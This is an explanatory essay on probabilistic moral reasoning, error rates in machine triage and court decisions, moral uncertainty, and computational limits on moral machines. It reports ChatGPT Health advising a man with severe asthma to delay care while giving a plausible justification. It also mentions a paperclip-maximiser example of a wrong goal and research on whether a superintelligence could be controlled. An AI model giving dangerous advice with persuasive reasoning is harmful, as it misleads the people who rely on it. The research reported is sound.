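# Probabilistic moral reasoning, the demand for certainty, and trust in fallible machines

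## Machines that make moral decisions, and how their errors are counted

Probabilistic moral reasoning means deciding what one ought to do while uncertain about the facts, the consequences or the right principle. The reasoner weighs how likely each possibility is and how much it would matter, then acts on that judgment, and is sometimes wrong. Doctors, judges and drivers do this every day. Computer programs now help decide who gets bail, which patient a doctor sees first and when a car brakes, and some of their choices are wrong too. Many people respond with a demand for certainty, meaning that they expect a machine to be free of error, or nearly so, before it is allowed to decide.

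In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises the public on symptoms and on how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it the fictional case of a 36-year-old man with asthma who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. Three physicians, working from clinical guidelines, had judged that he needed to go to an emergency department immediately. In 13 of 16 runs that included his test results, ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In its explanations, it noted his raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted it, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". Millions of people use the feature, and no clinician reviews its advice before they read it.

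A machine moral decision is any choice, made or largely settled by a machine, that can wrong or seriously harm someone, whether or not the machine represents moral reasons. If a machine tells a man who is wondering whether to go to hospital tonight that he can wait until tomorrow, the advice looks purely medical, but it is also a moral decision because he could die of it. He is free to ignore the advice, but he will probably stay at home, so the machine has largely settled the choice.

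Triage advice also involves a trade-off between sending too few people to hospital and sending too many. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that the first error can lead to deaths, while the second mainly wastes the health system's time and money. Every triage system therefore reflects a judgment about how many unnecessary trips are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, even if nobody wrote it down.

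Disputes about machines that make moral decisions concern three questions: whether error is unavoidable for any human or machine that makes such decisions in a complicated world, how much error people will accept from a machine, and how blame, or the lack of anyone to blame, affects what they accept. Answering them requires a way to classify a machine's mistakes and count how often each kind occurs.

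### Moral effects and moral reasons

In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds, a scheme he restated for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions happen to do good or harm, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built in by its designers. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting *from* ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts *according to* ethics. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free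 will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

Older triage software fits the scheme easily. A program that runs through a fixed list of questions and leans towards caution is an implicit agent. ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. Its banner directing people in crisis to a suicide helpline looks like a built-in safeguard, similar to a cash machine's, but it was unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who reported thinking about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when they added normal laboratory results. The underlying language model can also write fluently about duty, risk and consent, which looks much more like explicit agency, though this does not show whether those written reasons influence its advice. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*,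 an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) allowed that an explicit agent might only act "as if" it had general principles, and that its difference from an implicit agent may sometimes be one of degree.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If that is right, "decision" is a loose word for what a triage program does. Whether or not the program is an agent, the man with asthma is in the same danger and its errors are counted the same way. The distinction matters more for blame, because it is harder to justify blaming something that is not an agent.

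Moor thought robots could be ethically competent without being perfect, just as people can. Whether a perfect moral reasoner is possible is a question for theory. He thought the most serious objection to the project was that computers lacked common sense, but he answered that a machine without much of it might still do well enough in a limited job, such as deciding whom to help first after a hurricane.

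### Wrong about the facts, wrong about the aim

Measuring whether a machine decides "well enough" means accounting for two kinds of mistake. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, call the first an instrumental mistake, in which the machine has a false belief about the world or fails to foresee the result of an action. A triage program that classes a heart attack as a pulled muscle makes this kind of mistake. The second, a mistake of intention, concerns what the machine is trying to do or what it must not do along the way. Their stock example is a machine told to collect as many paperclips as possible, which works out that stealing them is efficient. Its beliefs about the world may be accurate, but it has the wrong goal or lacks a limit that its makers took for granted.

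A lawsuit in Brazil shows how one decision can draw both complaints. According to IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority*, relatives of a 32-year-old woman allege that a state system for allocating intensive-care beds scored her condition at 6.8 when it should have been 10, and that other patients therefore moved ahead of her during a five-day wait. The state health department says that transfers depend on finding a vacancy. If the family is right about the score, the system made an instrumental mistake. But someone could also object to the aim of prioritizing patients by severity rather than, for example, by chance of survival or time already waited. Correcting the score would not resolve that objection.

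Instrumental mistakes are comparatively easy to score because the correct answer eventually becomes known. For example, a program rates a caller's chest pain as not urgent, and a blood test the next day shows heart damage. Counting enough such cases gives an error rate.

There is no equivalent of the blood test for checking a machine's aims. An examiner could try to write the right aims down as rules and mark the machine against them, but Badea and Artus argue that this cannot fully work. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a machine can satisfy every rule in a way its makers would reject. They compare this with the "flying wedge" in early American football, in which a whole team linked arms and charged down the pitch in front of the ball carrier. This broke no rule, but the game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous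 and dull. It also left little room for the skill that people wanted from the game, though the rules didn't mention skill. Badea and Artus add that people may not know what they value until something threatens it. If so, some of the standards for judging mistakes of intention can be written only after the mistakes have happened.

Moor suggested asking the machine to justify its decisions. He reasoned that because people disagree about ethics, a persuasive justification would be better evidence of competence than agreement with some human's verdict. Badea and Artus would also ask for justifications, but they don't expect a conclusive chain of rules, and they would look at the values behind a choice and the machine's behaviour as a whole. The asthma case gives a further reason for caution, because ChatGPT Health justified its dangerous advice quite plausibly.

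A mistake of intention can also go unnoticed in answers that nobody marks as wrong. Half of the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote were borderline, meaning that the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. When those levels were "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time. None of those answers counts as an error, but together they amount to a policy of leaning away from the emergency department, and an error rate does not measure whether that policy is a good one.

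### One thousand calls about chest pain

Factual mistakes have a standard vocabulary, which a medical example can illustrate. Most Dutch out-of-hours clinics use a program called the Netherlands Triage System for telephone triage. A nurse enters the caller's answers, the program returns an urgency level, and the nurse can overrule it. *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* compared those urgency levels with the eventual diagnoses of 2,023 people who rang between 2014 and 2016. The table scales the paper's published rates to 1,000 callers. "Emergency" means a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening event, and "flagged" means the caller got a high urgency level, with a doctor seeing them within the hour.

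| Of 1,000 callers | Program alone | After nurses' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 103 | 121 |
| Emergencies missed (false negatives) | 38 | 20 |
| Other callers flagged (false positives) | 490 | 567 |
| Other callers correctly not flagged | 369 | 292 |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 86% |
| Specificity | 43% | 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 18% |

A false negative is a case that the program should have flagged but didn't, and a false positive is one that it flagged but shouldn't have. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 103 of the 141 emergencies, or 73%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 369 of 859. The base rate is how common the condition is among everyone judged, here 14.1%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it was 17%, so roughly five out of six urgent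 alerts were false alarms.

That last figure depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the callers had had emergencies, the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have had a positive predictive value of about 56%. When a machine is used to detect something rare, most of its alarms will be false even if it is a good detector.

The nurses' corrections caught 18 more emergencies per 1,000 calls and added 77 false alarms. They lowered overall accuracy, the share of all callers sorted correctly, from about 47% to 41%. A program that flagged nobody would score 86% but miss every heart attack, so a single accuracy figure can be nearly useless. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* found that nurses in Ontario correctly predicted whether emergency patients would need a hospital bed 85.8% of the time, but identified only 30 to 40% of those who did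 need one.

A machine's errors can be compared with a human benchmark, the measured error rate of people doing the same task. For chest-pain triage, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) uses a nurse who correctly refers 84 of 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 66 of 100 other patients. The doctors and laypeople surveyed wanted a machine to do better. The benchmark can be much lower. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), nurses and two chatbots triaged 1,505 children in Istanbul, 129 of them critically ill. Nurses recognised 37.2% of the critical cases, ChatGPT 4o 82.9% and Grok 3 97.7%. Grok 3 reached this rate by classing many children as critical, and almost two-thirds of those it flagged were not. A machine can also exceed a high benchmark. In *Large language models for acute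 coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, a specialised model caught 95.3% of cases, compared with 91.0% for a panel of 20 cardiologists.

Calling a machine "better than people" therefore means little without saying which people. It also matters who decides the correct answers. In the Istanbul study, the hospital's own paediatricians did, so their judgements were correct by definition, and nobody measured how often they would have agreed with one another. Researchers also define a safe answer differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports safe-triage rates from 81% to 97.6%, but the 81% includes only answers that matched a nurse's, while the 97.6% also includes over-cautious answers and some that were less cautious than the nurse's.

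The choice of cases can change an error rate just as much. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The 64 responses behind that figure covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. The system made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* puts the Dutch program's sensitivity for major events at 97.2%, far above the 73% in the table, though its sample included few such events.

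The answer format can also change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single-letter answer, A to D. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave an asthma case to five other leading models with and without that requirement. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, and two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 runs both ways. These results do not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors, because the team could not get access to it in Australia. Some models also did worse when the team removed the exam instructions from the original prompts. But the 52% figure comes from one particular test of the product and is an unreliable guide to how it responds to a frightened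 person's message. Newer models still under-triage some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

### Trusting a machine and its deserving trust

Trust in a machine is a person's attitude of relying on it, or being willing to. A machine is trustworthy if it does its task reliably enough, and with the right aim, for that reliance to be sensible. Attitude surveys and experiments measure trust. Error rates are evidence of trustworthiness, but only of how well the machine gets the facts right. A poll showing that most people distrust a triage program is therefore no evidence that the program is bad, and a program that people trust may be dangerous.

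The two roughly matched among the Dutch nurses, who let the program's urgency stand in about 87% of calls and overruled it in the rest, usually to raise the urgency. The share of emergencies caught rose from 73% to 86%. *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* therefore recommends using such systems critically rather than with "blind trust". Users can rely on a machine selectively only if they can learn where it tends to fail. Ramaswamy and colleagues make this point about the suicide helpline banner, since nobody could guess that normal blood results would switch it off. A machine that makes more errors but has a familiar weakness might be safer to work with.

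Even if a machine deserves trust, it may not be appropriate to let it decide. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

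## Theory: why moral reasoning must be probabilistic and cannot be perfect

The nurses who corrected the Dutch triage program caught more emergencies but also raised more false alarms. They could hardly have done one without the other, because they had to rely on what a frightened caller could describe over the phone. Moral decisions in a complicated world are probably like this in general, because whoever makes them lacks some of the facts, may be unsure which moral principle is right, and has too little time to work through every option. Any one of these limits is enough to cause mistakes, and both people and machines face them.

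### Deciding without all the facts

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts or what an action will lead to. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) calls this descriptive uncertainty and includes not knowing what other people want or intend. The usual way to handle it is to weigh each possible mistake by its probability.

Suppose someone has to act or hold back: convict or acquit, send an ambulance or not. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, or that the caller really has an emergency. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive, here a wrongful conviction or a wasted ambulance, and C_fn the cost of a false negative, a wrongful acquittal or a missed emergency. Correct decisions cost nothing on this scale. Acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. The expected cost of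 holding back is p × C_fn. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the rule:

act when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold falls to 1/20, and a caller with a 6% chance of a heart attack should go to hospital. We can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from people's choices how bad they must think one mistake is compared with the other. The Dutch nurses' corrections caught 18 more emergencies but added 77 false alarms, so they were worth making only if a missed emergency is at least 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably put the figure much higher.

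The best-known ratio of this kind comes from criminal law. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then C_fp is 10, C_fn is 1, and a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

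A court that followed this rule would knowingly convict some innocent people. Suppose it tries 1,000 defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty on the evidence. It convicts them all, and about 50 are innocent. Acquitting everyone would spare those 50 but free about 950 guilty people, which is 19 for each innocent person spared, and Blackstone's ratio allows only ten. The rule also doesn't minimize the total number of mistakes. If a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty, the court acquits, although it expects to be wrong in four out of five such cases.

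Blackstone didn't write about how much harm each kind of error does, and he can also be read as saying that courts should aim for ten wrongful acquittals to each wrongful conviction. A court could apply the 0.91 threshold faithfully and still end up with a very different ratio, because the ratio also depends on who comes to trial and how good the evidence is.

The court would need a threshold of 1 to be sure of never convicting an innocent person. The formula gives that figure only if acquitting the guilty does no harm. Since evidence never makes guilt certain, the court would have to acquit everybody. Demanding certainty has much the same effect on a machine, and in triage it isn't clear which decision would have to be certain. A program would send nobody to hospital if it had to be certain before sending them, and everybody if it had to be certain before letting them stay at home. In the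 second case, the emergency department would be too full to treat the man with asthma.

The argument from empirical uncertainty shows that even a perfectly reasonable judge, human or machine, will have an error rate above zero. An error here is a wrong result, even if the decision was reasonable given what the judge knew. A court that convicts an innocent person on good evidence has made an error in this sense, because an innocent person is in prison. Someone might object that the court was only unlucky and made no moral mistake. This is partly right, since blame usually depends on whether the decision was reasonable, not on its result.

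The rule also needs two inputs that are hard to get. The probabilities have to be roughly accurate, so that about 95 of every 100 defendants rated 95% likely to be guilty really are guilty. Someone also has to decide how bad each mistake is relative to the other, and data about defendants can't settle whether that ratio should be five to one, ten to one, or a hundred to one.

### Deciding without knowing the right principle

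That second input is a case of moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view or principle is right even when the facts are known. Baum and Slavkovik illustrate it with a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous Vietnam War image of a naked child fleeing an attack. Removing the post fits norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document, while leaving it up may offend the dignity of the woman in the picture, who is still alive.

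They then score the options on three features of the photograph. Leaving the post up gets two favourable marks and one unfavourable, and removing it gets one favourable, one unfavourable and one neutral. If the system permits any option with at least two favourable marks, leaving the post up is the only permitted option. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither is permitted. The facts and marks are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how the marks are combined.

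In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a way of choosing when unsure which moral theory is right. The decision-maker gives each theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is right. Each theory assigns every option a "choiceworthiness", a number for how strong the reasons in favour of it are. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies each theory's credence by the choiceworthiness it assigns, adds up the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness, and picks the option with the highest total.

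Suppose a moderator is 70% confident in a theory that puts public memory first and 30% confident in one that puts personal dignity first.

| Option | Memory theory (credence 0.7) | Dignity theory (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the photograph up | +10 | −40 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
| Remove it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The moderator should remove the photograph, despite thinking that removal is probably wrong. The court uses the same reasoning and arithmetic when it acquits a defendant who is probably guilty. Leaving the photograph up is the better choice only if the moderator's credence in the memory theory is above 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8. Baum and Slavkovik give a more general formula that covers uncertainty about both the situation and the correct moral theory. It multiplies an option's value under each pairing of situation and theory by the probability of that pairing,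 then adds the results.

Justifying the −40 is a serious difficulty. Someone who holds the dignity theory can say that leaving the photograph up is worse than removing it, and perhaps how much worse compared with other indignities, but the theory gives no way to convert its units into units of public memory. If the right figure is −20, leaving the photograph up scores 7 − 6 = +1 and the decision flips. If someone treats dignity as an absolute duty and assigns minus infinity, even a 1% credence in that theory is enough to decide the matter.

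For theories that share no common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling each theory's scores until all have the same statistical spread. With only two options, this makes the gap between them equally large on both theories, so the answer follows the theory with the higher credence. The photograph then stays up, which is the opposite of the answer in the table. Someone unsure which of these methods is right would need a further method for handling that doubt.

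Programmers have also had trouble combining moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman built a system in which moral theories vote on what to do. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), the system struggled because utilitarian theories give actions a score, while theories of duty tend to classify them only as permissible or impermissible.

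Baum and Slavkovik argue that a developer who asks the public what a machine should do only moves the moral question somewhere less visible. The developer still has to decide whose opinions count, how to collect them and which voting rule to use, and no voting rule has every property people would want. A poll may still be the fairest way to settle a dispute in practice, but it doesn't remove the doubt about whether the majority is right.

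So moral uncertainty adds a second source of error. The moderator who follows the table accepts, by their own estimate, a 70% chance of acting wrongly in order to avoid a 30% chance of doing something much worse.

### Too many options to work through

Even someone who knew all the facts and the right moral theory could take too long to work out what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) argues this using the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows in proportion to its size, or to the square or cube of its size. A problem is intractable if the steps double with every item added, because there are soon too many for any computer to finish.

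Stenseke's illustration is a salad bar with 30 ingredients. A customer in a hurry can score each ingredient and take the ones that score well, which needs only 30 judgements. Unfortunately this method puts sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, since both are delicious alone, and together they are horrible. To be sure of making the best salad, the customer has to judge every combination, and 30 ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, of them. At one per second that takes about 34 years. Thinking faster doesn't help for long. At a billion combinations per second, 30 ingredients take about a second, 50 take 13 days and 60 take 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

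Moral choices can combine in the same way, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. Consequentialism, the family of theories on which the right action is the one with the best outcome, therefore faces the salad problem. Stenseke first simplifies the problem by imagining an "oracle" that reports the value of any outcome in a single step. Even then, the number of questions for the oracle grows very quickly once the decision-maker can combine actions into plans, and faster still if the order of the actions matters.

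| Possible actions | Choosing one action | Choosing a plan, order ignored | Choosing a plan, order counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

Without the oracle, the decision-maker also has to predict what each action will cause. A standard tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, with eight variables that include whether it is raining, whether it is a public holiday and whether the operators are stressed. Eight variables are manageable, but calculating exact probabilities for large networks of arbitrary shape is "NP-hard". This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most experts believe none exists. Approximating the probabilities to within a guaranteed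 margin is also NP-hard.

Choosing well is even harder when the world changes unobserved. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has more children than babysitters and must decide which children to watch. A child who gets attention stays out of trouble, and the manager learns what that child is doing. The other children keep acting unobserved. The general form is called the "restless bandit" problem, and finding even an approximately best policy for it is intractable. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means that no program could do it in every case, however long it ran.

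Theories of duty, or deontology, are hard for a machine to apply, even though it can store the rule "in situation X, do Y" and look it up in one step. Somebody has to make sure that the machine recognises X when it occurs and that Y is right in every instance of X. Stenseke works through the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. If I consult only my own preferences, the calculation is trivial, but then a judge who doesn't want to go to prison must not send anyone there. If I consult the preferences of everyone affected, then two possible actions, five preferences and eight billion people require 80 billion checks, which a computer can do, but it has no way of finding out what eight billion people prefer. If the rule has to be the one that would benefit everybody most if everybody followed it, the machine has to find the best equilibrium in a game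 with many players, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

The third tradition Stenseke considers, virtue ethics, is about good character, which people acquire through practice. He treats this practice as a problem of learning from examples, to which a result called "no free lunch" applies. For example, a program that predicts sun or rain for each of three days faces eight possible weather histories. Any such program will be entirely right about one history, entirely wrong about another, and right about 50% of the days on average across all eight. A learner does better than chance only if its assumptions happen to suit the world it is in.

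Given suitable assumptions, learning works, though only up to a point. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a model of learning whose name, "probably approximately correct", is a fair summary of the thesis that moral reasoning is probabilistic and fallible. To choose among H possible rules so that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule is wrong in no more than a share ε of future cases, a learner needs about

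n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

examples. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and a 1% chance of failing to reach it, that comes to about 1,840 examples. Getting the error rate down to 0.1% takes about 18,400, and no finite number gets it to zero. The formula assumes that future cases resemble the past ones and that one of the candidate rules is actually right. For a moral learner it also assumes that somebody has labelled the examples correctly, and Stenseke considers this the real obstacle. A machine that learns courage from people's examples of courage can't tell whether they were right about courage.

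Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best they can do with limited resources. He credits parts of the idea to Reynolds (2005), who made an early analysis of how complex it is to evaluate ethical actions, and Brundage (2014), who discussed the computational limits of moral machines more informally. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), advises building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the particular human practice in which they will work.

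The same limits may apply to people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the view that an ordinary computer, given enough time, could compute anything that a physical system can. If that is right, and a brain is a physical system, then people can't solve undecidable problems either. Stenseke is more careful about extending his own results to people, because they use emotions, habits and relationships to decide what to do, and nobody knows what kind of computer the brain is, if it is one. Still, a person at the salad bar who goes with a hunch instead of comparing the billion combinations decides quickly, but with no guarantee of making the best choice.

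### How far the impossibility result reaches

Stenseke's results mostly describe the worst case, the hardest version of a problem that a machine might face. Ordinary cases can be far easier. A salad bar with five ingredients has only 31 combinations, few enough to check one by one. Many problems that are intractable in general become manageable when only one part of them is large, or when they have a convenient structure. For example, if each event in a Bayesian network depends only on the one before it, the probabilities are quick to calculate. Stenseke also grants that machine learning works much better in practice than the theory would suggest, and that one can learn little about a self-driving car from a complexity analysis unless the analysis starts from that car's actual abilities.

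Worst-case limits on computation sometimes matter little, as in triage. ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of urgency. It had enough time to compare them, and a faster computer wouldn't have stopped it from telling a man with severe asthma to wait. For a decision like this, the arguments from missing facts and disputed principles matter far more than the argument from computation.

Another reply is to use good approximations. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) had a program learn models of moral situations from data, in a format where the time needed to compute a probability grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They applied the method to lung cancer staging, teamwork and trolley problems. But the number of steps needed to calculate an action's blameworthiness still grows exponentially with the number of variables,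 although the program can save time by skipping situations that have no chance of occurring.

Stenseke replies that some problems have no good approximation. Where one exists, someone has to decide how close to the best is close enough, and that is itself a moral question. If the best available action is worth 100, a proof that the machine will always find one worth at least 50 may not reassure anyone. In the Bayesian case, the shortcuts work when the network has a simple shape or when no probability is very close to zero, and real situations may not meet either condition.

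Many moral theorists would say that comparing a plan with the best one is beside the point, because morality requires people to avoid doing wrong, not to find the best of a billion plans. Stenseke replies that the line between permissible and impermissible then needs the same sort of justification as a margin of approximation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that avoiding impermissible acts is intractable. Lindner and colleagues, whom he cites, found that checking a plan against a simple set of forbidden acts takes time proportional to the plan's length, while checking it against utilitarianism is intractable. Stenseke also allows that a machine with only harmless actions available, such as a toaster, could be morally perfect. His conclusion therefore holds for machines that have many options in an open and changing world, but not for every device one might call moral.

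Consequentialists can reply that the classic utilitarians, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, offered their principle as the standard for what makes an action right and did not expect anyone to calculate with it before each choice. On this view, the fact that the calculation is intractable is not evidence against the principle, but it does mean that anyone who tries to meet the standard will sometimes fail, whatever shortcut they use.

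It is not necessarily impossible to establish whether a machine is moral, despite a stronger-sounding claim, based on Rice's theorem, that nobody ever could. Roughly, the theorem is that no single procedure can examine every possible computer program and always determine correctly whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used reasoning of this kind to argue that people could not guarantee control over a superintelligent machine. Fox shows that the theorem does not in general carry over to traits such as being moral or being safely contained, though for some traits it may still be impossible to decide whether a machine has them.

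Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a test that works on all programs. Someone could still prove something about a particular program. If a triage program accepts a finite number of forms and always answers within a second, an inspector could in principle feed it every form and read the answers. People might disagree about whether the answers were morally right, but for reasons unrelated to computability.

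### Duties that don't depend on the odds

Weighing mistakes by their probability seems natural for triage but less so for promises, lies and rights. Most people would say that a doctor who lies to a patient about a diagnosis has done something wrong, even if the lie was very likely to do good. This limits the argument from uncertainty. People usually know whether they are lying, so they could keep a duty not to lie without a single failure. Duties about what happens to other people are different, because nobody fully controls that.

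Even the duty not to punish the innocent fits the threshold rule badly. In a long-discussed legal puzzle, a distant witness sees 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while one hides, and nobody can tell who hid. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, which is above Blackstone's 0.91, so under the rule a court should convict any of them, or even all of them. Most people think this would be unjust because no evidence singles out any prisoner. If they are right, a fair conviction depends on the kind of evidence as well as the probability of guilt. The puzzle also applies with some force to machines that judge individuals by group statistics.

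Someone who believes in absolute duties still has to say what to do about risk. Kolker and colleagues, drawing on the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, point out that forbidding every action with any chance of breaking a rule would forbid far too much, including driving a car. The usual fix is to forbid an action only when the chance of a violation passes some limit, which leaves the question of where to set that limit. Allowing a bigger risk for a bigger benefit is appealing, but it turns the duty into a complicated form of utilitarianism, which its defenders wanted to avoid.

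Kolker and colleagues are just as critical of expected utility, the method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, which most programmers of moral machines have used when they dealt with uncertainty at all. Their main complaint is that it requires a single number for every outcome. In an example of Hansson's, someone may either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is obviously worth more than an apple, but it hardly makes sense to ask whether it is worth a hundred apples or a thousand, and 1,001 apples are no more tempting than 1,000. They also repeat three criticisms that Brundage collected: that theories of this kind ignore special ties to family and friends, tend to favour the majority over the rights of minorities and individuals, and demand too much of people.

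The complaint about numbers has less force in this example, because anyone who thinks the holiday is worth more than two apples should toss the coin, whatever the holiday's exact value. Triage is often similar, since any sensible weighting of the harms leads to the same decision about a man who can't catch his breath. The complaint matters in close cases, such as the moderator's, where −40 and −20 led to opposite decisions.

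Hansson's alternative is hypothetical retrospection, which Kolker and colleagues turned into a program. The decision-maker lists how each option might turn out, imagines standing at the end of each outcome, and asks whether the choice would still be defensible given what they knew when they made it. If you toss the coin and win, you have nothing to regret. If you lose, you have nothing, but you can say you had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up an even chance of Hawaii for it. Only tossing the coin is defensible from every endpoint, so you should toss it. If no option is defensible from every endpoint, the decision-maker picks the one that is most acceptable in its most likely outcomes.

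"Regret" here means finding a flaw in the original reasoning, not feeling bad, since people often feel terrible about things they could not have foreseen. The comparison is always between options, and the arguments can come from any moral theory. The program lets the user list states that a duty forbids, such as having deceived someone, and sort benefits into classes so that no number of apples can outweigh a holiday. Kolker and colleagues tried the program on an imaginary automated library.

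For the man with asthma, the method clearly favours advising him to go to hospital. That advice is easy to defend even if he turns out to be fine. But if he is advised to stay at home and dies, the adviser cannot justify it by saying that his symptoms would probably have passed and that he was spared an evening in a waiting room.

Hypothetical retrospection still depends on probability. The loser of the coin toss has a good excuse because the chance of winning was one half. With a chance of one in a million, the excuse would sound foolish, and the decision-maker has to judge where in between it stops being good enough. Sorting benefits into classes makes this judgment more pressing. If a holiday beats any number of apples, then someone who simply multiplies value by probability will prefer even the faintest chance of a holiday to a certain apple. The method lets people reason about risk without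 pretending to have exact values, and it openly allows that a right choice can end badly.

### What unavoidable error leaves open

Anyone or anything that makes moral decisions in an open and changing world, including judges, nurses and programs, will therefore sometimes get them wrong, whether by multiplying probabilities, following rules or imagining looking back on the decision. No decision-maker could meet a strict demand for certainty. In practice, demanding certainty from a machine means choosing whatever happens when it does nothing.

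It doesn't follow that any particular error rate is acceptable. Suppose two courts both convict whenever guilt is more than 10/11 likely. In the first, the police investigate thoroughly, and each convicted defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. In the second, the evidence is thin, and each is 92% likely to be guilty. Out of 1,000 convictions, the first court imprisons about 10 innocent people and the second about 80. Both courts follow Blackstone's ratio, so the ratio can't justify either number. The second court could imprison far fewer innocent people if somebody paid for better detective work.

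Machines, too, can make avoidable errors even though some error is unavoidable. Physicians got the asthma case right, and ChatGPT Health usually did not. Valiant's formula supports the point more generally, because on its assumptions more examples always make a lower error rate possible, though never zero. How low the rate should be before a machine may decide, and whether matching people is enough, depend on the stakes and on what would have to be given up for better performance.

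## Theory: whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

One natural limit for a machine's error rate is the human error rate. Suppose a country's judges wrongly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants, and a program given the same cases would wrongly jail 30. Banning the program then puts 20 more innocent people in prison per 1,000 cases. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which 20 of the 50 the program would have spared.

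According to the comparative argument, refusing to use a machine that errs less than the people it would replace leads to avoidable deaths or injustice. This assumes that the machine's errors are as bad as the people's. If a program jailed fewer innocent people only by freeing a larger number of dangerous people, someone would have to weigh the two kinds of mistake, as in the threshold rule.

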